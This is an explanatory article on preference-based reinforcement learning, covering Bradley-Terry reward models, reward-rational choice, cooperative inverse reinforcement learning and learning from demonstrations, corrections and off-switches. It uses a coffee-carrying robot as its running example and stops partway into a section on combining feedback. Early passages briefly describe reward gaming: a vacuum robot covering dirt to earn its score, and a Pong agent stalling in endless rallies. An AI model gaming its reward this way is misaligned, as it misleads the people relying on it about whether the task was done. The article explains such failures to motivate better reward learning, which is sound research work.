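# Learning human preferences from many interactions in preference-based reinforcement learning

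## Preferences, rewards and skills: what the learner has to find out

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from people's judgements about which behaviour is better, instead of from a hand-written rule that scores behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to score highly under such a rule, but the rule is hard to write well. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns its score once all the dirt is gone. The robot detects dirt only through a camera, so it can earn the score by covering the dirt up instead of removing it. A person who compares the two resulting floors can easily say which is better.

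Two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It is now better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune large language models. Some authors treat the two names as synonyms, but Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF for the wider family of methods, which also includes learning from corrections, ratings and plain language. They keep the older name for learning from relative judgements, such as "this one is better than that one".

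### A robot with cups and bins

Suppose a robot arm carries cups of coffee for one person across a desk with a laptop on it, and also sorts objects into bins. It can already complete both tasks, but it doesn't know how this person wants them done. It has to learn how far to keep the coffee from the laptop, how much longer the person is willing to wait for a safer path, whether to hold a mug by the handle or the rim, and which bin the mugs go in.

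Both halves of the case come from real experiments. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) had people push a robot arm when it held a cup at the wrong angle, carried it too far above the table or passed too close to a laptop. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scene, in which an arm delivers a mug past a laptop, a table and a person. The bins come from *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot took objects off a conveyor belt and sorted them into three bins for a person whose preferences it didn't know at the start.

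A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions. One delivery of one cup is a trajectory: where the arm, the cup and the laptop are at each moment, and how the arm moves next. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each trajectory a number, higher for what the person wants more. The usual construction scores every step and adds up the scores:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $T$ is the number of steps, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the robot takes there, and $r$ is the score for that single step. (Many versions also shrink the later scores by a discount factor, so that what happens soon counts for more.)

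Suppose each step gets a reward of −0.1, because the person dislikes waiting, and each step with the cup above the laptop gets a further −1. The straight route takes 10 steps, 2 of them above the laptop, for a total of −3. A detour takes 20 steps, none above the laptop, for a total of −2, so the detour is better. If the extra penalty were only 0.4, the straight route would be better, with a total of −1.8. Both versions describe a person who wants fast coffee and a dry laptop, but they differ in how much delay the person would accept to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot has to learn this trade-off.

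Bajcsy and colleagues get the step scores from *features*, measurable aspects of the situation that a designer picks in advance, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the person's preference is the list of weights. Hwang and colleagues' simulation has five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each weight is plus one, minus one or zero. For the laptop, plus one means the person wants the mug kept close to it, minus one means they want it kept away, and zero means they don't care. Even this coarse scheme allows 242 different preferences.

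A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, while the reward function describes what the person wants. If somebody moves the laptop to the other end of the desk, a robot whose policy was trained only on the old layout may carry the coffee straight over it, but the old reward function still ranks every route correctly. This is one reason to learn the reward function, even though a learner could in principle learn a policy directly from the person's judgements. Wirth and colleagues found both approaches in the literature, along with a third that learns to predict which of two trajectories the person would choose. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, learning a reward has since become the dominant approach.

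A *skill* is a policy for one kind of task, such as moving a mug. Vats and colleagues give each skill an extra input, the *preference parameter*, so the same skill can grasp the mug by the handle or the rim and put it in one bin or another. The robot may therefore be competent at moving mugs but not know which grasp or bin the person prefers.

### The training loop

The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons is a loop. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it the form that most later work builds on:

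1. The agent acts. Its current policy produces trajectories, which at the beginning are more or less random flailing.
2. The system picks two short clips from those trajectories and shows them to a person, who says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The system fits a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a score for each step, to all the answers so far.
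4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects as much predicted reward as possible.

The improved policy then produces new trajectories, and the person compares clips from them. In practice the stages run at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the person's answers. The reward model saves human effort because the person judges only a small sample of the behaviour and the model scores the rest.

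Fitting the model requires some assumption about how a person's answers relate to the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2. It depends only on the difference between the two totals, much as the predicted result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' Elo ratings.

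The detour has a total of −2 and the straight route has a total of −3. The difference is 1, so under the model, the person picks the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. If the straight route spent 5 steps above the laptop, its total would be −6, the difference would be 4, and the probability would rise to about 98%. If two routes have equal totals, the person picks each with probability 50%.

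Learning reverses this calculation. The system starts from the person's answers and looks for step scores that make them probable. The error for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The model gave the detour a probability of 73%, so the error is 0.31 if the person picks the detour and 1.31 if they pick the straight route. The larger error changes the scores more. A single odd answer doesn't override the others, because the system minimises the sum of the errors over every comparison in the database.

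The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but people do sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, which lowers the 98% above to about 93%.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Before 2017, people had trained agents from human comparisons, but on small problems, often with a few hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this approach would work with large neural networks and no hand-made features, using eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. The agents did not receive the true score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, with each clip lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

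People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. With 700 comparisons, agents on the robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a comparable agent trained on the real score, because the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

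In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, although nobody had a reward function for the behaviour. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the backflip is weaker evidence about untrained users than the tasks judged by contractors. Even for the contractors' tasks, each robotics result with human answers comes from a single run.

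Another experiment shows why the method alternates between collecting comparisons and training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the policy optimized that part. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Nobody could mark this behaviour down because it didn't appear in the early clips. A cup-carrying robot could go wrong in the same way if its owner judged only its clumsy first attempts.

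Roboticists still use this scheme. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the judgements of whole trajectories and the fitted reward model, and adds people's stated reasons to the training data. However, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most robotics research on learning from human preferences replaces the person with an oracle, a programmed reward function that answers the comparisons, because real answers cost too much. Christiano and colleagues tested both, and on the robotics tasks a human answer was typically worth between half an oracle answer and a whole one. The query counts in oracle studies are therefore probably somewhat lower than the number people would need to answer.

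Researchers have also turned to fixed collections of comparisons to reduce costs. *SPLC* (2026), a method for robots that steer through crowds, generates its preference labels automatically from a set of criteria, on the grounds that continually questioning people is expensive and that people often struggle to give enough accurate answers. The endless rallies in Pong are a reason for some caution about fixed collections. However, the Pong agent kept exploring after the answers had stopped, which is a harsher test than learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

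### Two meanings of "many interactions"

An *interaction* here is one occasion when the person gives the agent information by answering, demonstrating, correcting or simply acting. The claim that a robot learns a preference "from many interactions" can mean two different things.

"Many interactions" can mean many pieces of evidence about one fixed preference. For example, a person may want a robot to keep cups away from a laptop all week. On Monday they nudge the robot's arm aside, on Wednesday they compare two clips, and on Friday they carry a cup across the desk while the robot watches. Each event is a separate clue to the same hidden weights. Bajcsy and colleagues' method treats pushes this way. It assumes that the pushes are independent given the weights, and its estimate is a starting guess plus one term for each push. If a push implies a route farther from the laptop than the one the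 robot had planned, the weight on that distance goes up. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game are also many pieces of evidence about one fixed preference.

The phrase can also mean one long interaction whose steps depend on each other. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) train language models from judgements that compare two entire conversations. Their example is a chatbot that asks the user for more details when it could have answered at once. Whether it was right to ask depends on the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it, so someone who sees only that one turn can hardly judge it. Similarly, suppose the robot puts the cup down, slides the laptop aside and picks the cup up again. In a two-second clip, that looks like a failed delivery. More clips of the same length wouldn't help much, because the missing information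 lies later in the trajectory.

Physical corrections can blur the boundary. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that one correction is enough in simple situations but complex tasks often need several, and that earlier research learned from each correction separately even though they are interconnected. For example, the person might push the arm away from the laptop, tilting the cup in the process, and then straighten the cup with a second push. The first push alone is evidence that the person likes tilted cups, but the two pushes together are evidence that the person wants a level cup and a dry laptop and, with only one free hand, has to correct them one at a time.

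### The disagreement

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of human feedback as a choice that reveals something about a reward function. Vats and colleagues contrast this framework with their own work by the number of interactions, meaning separate pieces of evidence, needed to learn a preference. They describe a preference in the earlier framework as "implicit in the feedback provided by the human and the skill being taught", and say the robot must learn it through multiple interactions. Their own robot represents a preference as a discrete parameter that a skill has to respect, and learns it in one interaction by asking the person to pick from all the available options.

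Vats and colleagues' description differs a little from the original work by Jeon and colleagues, which discusses rewards and choices, gives skills no special role, and sets no minimum number of interactions. In that framework, one piece of feedback already changes the robot's belief about the reward, and further pieces change it more. The "must" is therefore best read as Vats and colleagues' judgement of how much a robot can learn in practice from a single piece of feedback.

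When a person nudges the desk robot's arm away from the laptop, Jeon and colleagues treat this as choosing that nudge over every other nudge the person could have given, and over leaving the arm alone. The robot uses the choice as evidence about the reward, but it may need much more evidence to tell how much delay the person would accept to keep the laptop dry. In Vats and colleagues' approach, the robot holds up a mug, asks which bin it belongs in, and can use the answer for every later mug.

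## The view that every piece of feedback is a choice that reveals a reward

To interpret a nudge as a choice, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and how each option would have affected the cup's path. Jeon and colleagues build their framework, *reward-rational choice*, from a *choice set*, which contains the person's options, and a *grounding*, which maps each option to trajectories. They argue that once a designer has specified both, much human behaviour becomes evidence about the reward function, including behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. For example, a robot that finds shoes in a neat row at the front door can infer something about what the household wants before anyone speaks to it, because someone must have arranged them.

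### How a choice becomes evidence

The grounding is necessary because a reward function gives numbers only to trajectories. It has no number for the sentence "Keep away from the laptop", or for a press of the off switch. But the robot can work out which trajectories the sentence or the press would lead to, and score those. The framework then assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options more often, with a probability exponential in the reward:

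$$P(c^* \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $c^*$ is the option the person chose, $\mathcal{C}$ is the choice set, $\psi$ is the grounding and $R$ is the reward function. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta = 0$, they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches one. If an option stands for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. With two trajectories in the choice set and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

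The robot starts with a *belief*, a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the desk robot considers only two possible extra penalties for each step above the laptop, 1 and 0.4, and starts with them equally likely. It offers the straight route and the detour, and the person picks the detour. Someone with the larger penalty would do so 73% of the time, and someone with the smaller penalty 45% of the time. The robot's belief in the larger penalty therefore rises from 50% to 62%.

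If the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational, the same answer becomes a hard constraint. The detour is the better route only when the penalty exceeds 0.5, so the robot can discard the smaller penalty. Many older methods work this way. They are simpler, but one mistake by the person can permanently eliminate the true reward.

The choice set is explicit in a comparison, because the person sees both clips, but implicit in a demonstration, where the robot assumes that the person could have taken any possible route even though nobody displayed them all. Jeon and colleagues see both a strength and a risk in implicit choice sets. The person searches through options that no robot could show them, but the robot doesn't observe the set, and a wrong guess about it can produce a wrong reward.

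### Where the exponential comes from

Psychologists and economists have long used the Boltzmann formula to describe human choices, but its exponential can look arbitrary. Jeon and colleagues derive it from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best. They assume that a person's choices are worth, on average, $\varepsilon$ less than the best option available, and that the robot knows nothing else about how the person chooses.

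Many patterns of choice fit that description. Take three routes worth −2, −3 and −6, and a person who loses half a point on average. They might split their choices evenly between the two better routes and never take the worst. Or they might take the best route seven times in eight and the worst route the eighth time. Either pattern includes something the robot has no grounds to believe, for instance that the person never takes the third route. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that still fit what is known. In symbols, the robot looks for the probabilities $p_c$ that solve

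$$\max_p \; -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c p_c = 1, \quad \sum_c p_c\, R(\psi(c)) = R_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, $\lambda$ to the first and $\beta$ to the second, and sets the derivative for each $p_c$ to zero:

$$-\log p_c - 1 + \lambda + \beta R(\psi(c)) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_c \propto e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}$$

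This is the Boltzmann formula, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is the multiplier on the person's average reward. For the three routes, a loss of half a point gives a $\beta$ of about 0.67 and probabilities of about 63%, 32% and 4%. A smaller loss means a larger $\beta$. Someone who loses as much as they would by picking at random has a $\beta$ of zero, and someone who loses more than that has a negative $\beta$.

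The derivation shows that the formula adds no assumption beyond the average loss, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. It also fixes $\beta$ for only one choice set at a time, so a person who loses half a point on average among these routes may have a different $\beta$ when they push an arm or type a sentence.

### The rug

Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to feedback that earlier researchers had mostly studied separately:

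| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Press the switch, or leave it alone | The trajectory so far and then standing still, or the planned trajectory |
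| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | An even mix of the trajectories that comply |
| Reward or punishment | Approve, or disapprove | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | An even mix of the past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

The running example is a robot that has to cross a small grid with a rug in it. The reward function has three weights, one for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. At the start, any combination of weights is possible. The example uses the hard-constraint version, so each piece of feedback rules out some combinations.

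If the person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the path around, the robot can discard every reward function in which going on the rug is good, which is half of the space. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A correction also gives it no information about the goal. When the person pushes the robot off the rug, the grounding bends the rest of the planned path smoothly through the new point but keeps the two ends fixed, so every possible push results in a path to the goal. A demonstration rules out more reward functions. Its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the edge of the rug, so the robot can also discard the reward functions in which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good.

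Switching a robot off gives it information about the reward, because the person could have done nothing and let it carry on. If someone stops a robot on its way to the rug, the robot can infer that standing still for the rest of the time is better than what it was about to do. It should then avoid the same plan in future, as well as halting now.

When the feedback is language, the choice set can keep a robot from obeying an instruction too literally. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still could have given a better instruction. Because the formula divides by the value of all the instructions the person might have given, the existence of that better instruction makes it less likely that the person wanted the robot to stay still. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the framework reproduces a standard model of it, the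 rational speech acts model.

The grounding for praise and complaint is less obvious. Experiments have found that people judge a robot against their expectations, so a learner that adds up praise as plus one and complaint as minus one can misread them. The same slow delivery may please an owner who expected a spill and annoy one who expected better. Jeon and colleagues therefore let a complaint stand for the trajectory the person had expected. The robot has to guess that trajectory because it may never have seen it.

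The state of the room is the strangest case, because the person gives no feedback at all. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains the idea with a house of cards. People know not to knock one over without being told, because it obviously took effort to build and people don't make that effort for things they don't care about. In its other example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door without mentioning the vase on the shortest route. If people have been walking through that room for some time and the vase is still intact, they have probably been going around it. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path supports the same inference. In the rug example, the robot can learn about as much from the state of the room as from a correction or an instruction.

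This view also covers reward functions that engineers write by hand. An engineer chooses one of the many they could have written because it produces good behaviour in the situations they tested. The robot can treat that choice as evidence about what the engineer wanted, without trusting the reward function in situations the engineer never considered. A robotic vacuum cleaner that interpreted its reward function this way would have some reason to doubt that the engineer wanted it to hide dirt, even if hiding it earned a high reward.

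All this makes a good case for a single formula. Every kind of feedback becomes a probability of the same form, so a robot can combine different kinds and calculate which kind of question is likely to be most informative. Anyone who invents a new kind of feedback also knows what to specify. But to fit the formula, Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original methods for switching off, reward and punishment, and the state of the room. For the room, the earlier algorithm added up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. Their version averages the rewards of those pasts, which generally gives a different answer.

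Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model how a person gives demonstrations, makes comparisons and switches the robot off, and studies which environments and feedback a teacher should select. Other work keeps the framework's exponential formula but changes the rest. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several types of feedback, simulates preferences and demonstrations with Boltzmann formulas, but for stops it simulates a person whose chance of intervening at each moment depends on how much reward the robot has already lost. That may be closer to how people use an off switch, since they rarely decide once and for all whether to press it.

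### A preference inside a skill

Demonstrations show what Vats and colleagues mean when they call a preference implicit in the skill being taught. Suppose the person guides the desk robot's gripper by hand through one delivery, grasping the mug by the handle, going around the laptop and setting the mug down on the far side. They could have moved the gripper in any other way, such as leaving the mug where it was, dropping it halfway, holding it by the rim or carrying it over the keyboard.

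The robot learns from all of these omissions at once. The person delivered the mug when they could have left it, so delivering mugs is worth something. They also went around the laptop when they could have gone over it, so keeping clear of the laptop is worth some delay. The formula has one reward function and a single sum over alternatives, which includes both failed deliveries and careless ones, so it doesn't separate what people would ordinarily call the task (delivering the mug) from a preference about how to do it (avoiding the laptop). The robot then learns both by finding a policy that scores well under the inferred reward.

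This is attractive if the robot knows nothing, because one demonstration covers both needs. But if the robot can already deliver mugs, much of the evidence in the demonstration confirms what it already knew, that mugs should arrive, and only the rest concerns the laptop. Vats and colleagues start from a robot with working skills, which partly explains why they see the earlier framework as slow.

A full trajectory is also an awkward unit for a choice, since nobody decides on a whole delivery in one go. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* splits the demonstration into a series of smaller choices, one action at a time:

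$$P(\tau \mid R) = \prod_{t} \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_t, a_t)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s_t, b)}}$$

The sum runs over the actions $b$ that were possible at that moment. $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the total reward the person can expect if they take action $a_t$ now and act well from then on. A move away from the laptop may have a low immediate reward but a high $Q$ because it leads to a good route.

### Teachers who want to be understood

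So far the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. A person who knows that the robot is watching may behave differently. For example, they might swing the mug around the laptop in an exaggerated arc that they wouldn't use on their own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the older name for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.) Both players act, and both observe the situation and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, given by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function.

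Because the robot and the person share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so neither needs a separate incentive. The shared reward also keeps the robot from adopting the person's goals for itself, which can happen with plain imitation. A robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning could infer that coffee is valuable and try to get some for itself. In the game, the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee.

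An example in the paper shows why good teaching can differ from good performance. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

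Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's output is worth 0.02 less, and the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while the expert who ignores the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

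If a robot that learns from demonstrations assumes it is watching an expert, the person's best response can therefore be to stop behaving like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect experienced users to break the assumption. They tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the expert demonstration, the demonstrator went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. In an instructive demonstration, the demonstrator visited both of the good areas, and the robot did significantly better on every measure. The teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy teacher, because a robot learns nothing if it expects pure noise, and if it expects perfection, it can't tell apart the many reward functions that would lead to the same path.

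An algorithm computed those demonstrations, so the experiment shows that teaching helps, but not that people do it well. Solving such games also took a lot of computation. The early method had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible preference, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor. Because the person knows everything relevant, an algorithm can calculate their best action directly for each plan the robot might follow. In the paper's kitchen example, a person who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup has four possible actions at each step, and so does the robot. The old method had to consider 64 combinations per step, and the new one considers four. With ten recipes,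 the old method would have to consider about four million, and the new one still only four. The new method also works if the person is Boltzmann-rational instead of perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the person deliberately took worse actions that revealed more about their preference, and the robot learned faster.

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that robots should not always assume they are being taught. They imagine a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and a person who demonstrates a route. A *literal* person takes any good route, so if grass is allowed they use grass or pavement equally often. A *pedagogic* person would walk on the grass whenever it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person walks on the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is literal, it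 now thinks it two-thirds likely that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong if the person was just walking somewhere.

They prove that mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is always worse than the reverse, at least when each robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes and the teaching helps a literal robot. The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that person. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person adjusts their behaviour to help it. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one. Together, these steps rank the pedagogic robot with a literal person last of the four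 pairings.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from sixty online participants, who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, some safe and some that carried a penalty. In one condition, people were told only to score points. In the other, they were told that a learner would see their path. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, although the difference in that condition was not significant. One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the would-be teachers, whereas the literal model was the better fit for about 90% of those who were just scoring points. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified. For now, interpreting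 demonstrations literally looks like the safer default, even though people do have an incentive to teach.

### The type of feedback as evidence

A person who can both push a robot and switch it off also chooses between the two. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice*. If the owner of the desk robot hits the off switch when they could easily have nudged the arm, they presumably thought that no nudge would help, but the robot can't infer this if it considers only the press.

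They model it with the same formula, one level up. The options are now the types of feedback:

$$P(\text{type } i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0 V_j}}$$

$V_i$ is the average reward of the trajectories that the person would produce with feedback of type $i$, allowing for their usual errors. $\beta_0$ measures how well they choose between types, separately from how well they push or talk. The robot multiplies the probability of choosing the type by the ordinary probability of the particular push or press within that type.

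The experiment used a grid with a goal and a patch of lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was better, while in the other the lava lay elsewhere and a correction was better. One robot interpreted only the feedback it received, and another also considered the feedback the person could have given but didn't.

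When the person switched the robot off in the first layout, the second robot became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected it in the second layout, it inferred that reaching the goal mattered, because the person could have stopped it and chose not to. In both cases it ruled out more reward functions, and it later lost less reward in new environments. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person picked the feedback type at random, and grew as they picked more carefully.

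These conditions are favourable because the simulated person followed exactly the equation that the robot used to interpret them. In a further test, giving the robot the wrong value of $\beta_0$ did little harm as long as the person chose between types of feedback with at least moderate care. It did considerable harm when the person chose at random and the robot treated the choice as informative. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if the person is poor at such choices. A real owner may also press the switch because it is the nearest option. The formula could account for effort, as they point out, but the robot would then have to know how much effort each option takes.

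### Learning from the person's own work

Most people who work alongside a robot are too busy with the job to give constant feedback, but they act throughout it, and if those actions are choices, each one is evidence of what they prefer. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method called PIE on this idea and tested it on making pizzas. The robot fetches ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. Both know which pizza they are making, but the robot doesn't know in which order the person likes to add the ingredients or how many containers they will tolerate on the worktop at once.

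This arrangement separates the task from the preference, unlike a demonstration in the original framework. The total reward is a known goal reward plus a preference reward with eight unknown weights. The central assumption is that the same eight weights apply to both partners. If the person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot treats this as a choice over everything else the person could have done at that moment and infers that it should fetch cheese first. The person can also press a button to approve or reject what the robot has just done. Approval means the action was better than the robot's other options, and rejection means the others were better.

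In simulation, after ten pizzas, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.15 when the robot used both the buttons and the person's actions, 0.25 with the buttons alone, and 0.24 with the actions alone. The actions were therefore about as informative as the explicit button feedback, and the person supplied them without extra effort.

The results with people were weaker. Twenty-one participants each made three pizzas with a real robot arm, while a small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to press the buttons. The errors were 0.85 for the combination, 0.91 for actions and 1.01 for buttons. The combination ranked first, as it did in simulation, but the overall difference between the methods was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A more practical measure is the share of robot actions that would go against the person's preference. Actions alone did slightly better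 than the combination on this measure (33% against 36%), and buttons alone did worst (47%).

Three pizzas provide little data, which may account for part of the gap. The participants also chose their preference from a list the experimenters gave them and practised it first, so their preferences were easier to infer than those of someone following their own habits at home. Candon and colleagues call the findings modest. The study gives the idea only weak support so far, but I would not read it as evidence against the idea.

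Actions suit this treatment because the robot can list what else the person might have done. A scowl is harder to treat as a choice, because people don't pick it from a set of options and it doesn't correspond to a particular trajectory. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to predict reward from facial expressions and head movements, without a choice model. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and hit obstacles. They knew their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but not that anyone would use their reactions for teaching. The trained network could rank the events by reward, and it gave some useful signal on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans. Unlike reward-rational choice, this method requires first collecting reactions to a task with a known reward. Jeon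 and colleagues accept that their approach won't fit every kind of feedback.

### Choice sets too large to write down

The formula divides by a sum over the whole choice set. That sum has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one for every trajectory the person could have shown. A robot that makes 20 moves on a grid, choosing among four directions each time, has about a trillion possible trajectories. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that this makes the framework hard to apply directly when the reward is a neural network and the situations are complex. Approximations exist, but they tend to rely on simple rewards, small worlds or careful sampling. Brown, Ek and Mullins also object that a single choice can't express a ranking of several demonstrations, or a demonstration of what not to do.

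Their answer is to compare only trajectories that somebody has actually recorded. Each piece of feedback becomes a *partial ordering*, a list of which recorded trajectories are better than which others, with gaps allowed. A good demonstration ranks above everything the robot has done so far, and a bad demonstration ranks below it. For each trajectory $\tau_i$ in the ordering, the person in effect chooses it from a set that contains only itself and the trajectories ranked below it:

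$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

If the current reward model assigns a reward of −2 to a demonstration and −3, −5 and −6 to the robot's three attempts, the probability of choosing the demonstration is about 70%, and training adjusts the model to raise it. The robot then practises with the new reward, its new attempts are added to the list of alternatives, and the cycle repeats.

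Brown and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm, LEOPARD, on four standard simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. Given both preferences and good demonstrations, it beat the common practice of training on demonstrations first and refining with comparisons afterwards on all four tasks. It also beat a method that imitates demonstrations and learns from preferences together on all four. The comparison somewhat favours LEOPARD because the researchers set the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, and only LEOPARD could use the rankings of the demonstrations. A computer generated all the feedback from the true reward.

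Mixing more types of feedback didn't always help. Good demonstrations alone gave the best results on the lander and walker tasks, while the full mixture, which included bad demonstrations, did best only on a task about avoiding a cliff. Comparisons combined with good demonstrations did consistently well.

The smaller choice set also has drawbacks. The method assumes that a good demonstration is better than the robot's past and future attempts, which stops being true if the robot outperforms its teacher. It also can't use some of the kinds of feedback that made the original framework appealing, because it admits only recorded trajectories. Brown and colleagues offer no version for physical corrections, language or the state of the room, which require the robot to reason about things that nobody recorded.

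## Why one interaction leaves the reward undetermined

Even when the robot has the right choice set and grounding, one choice is rarely enough to determine what the person wants. People answer unreliably, so any single answer may be wrong, and even a correct answer fits many different reward functions. Repeating the question helps with unreliable answers, but the robot can't tell these reward functions apart until the person faces a different choice.

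### Adding up unreliable answers

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c))}}$$

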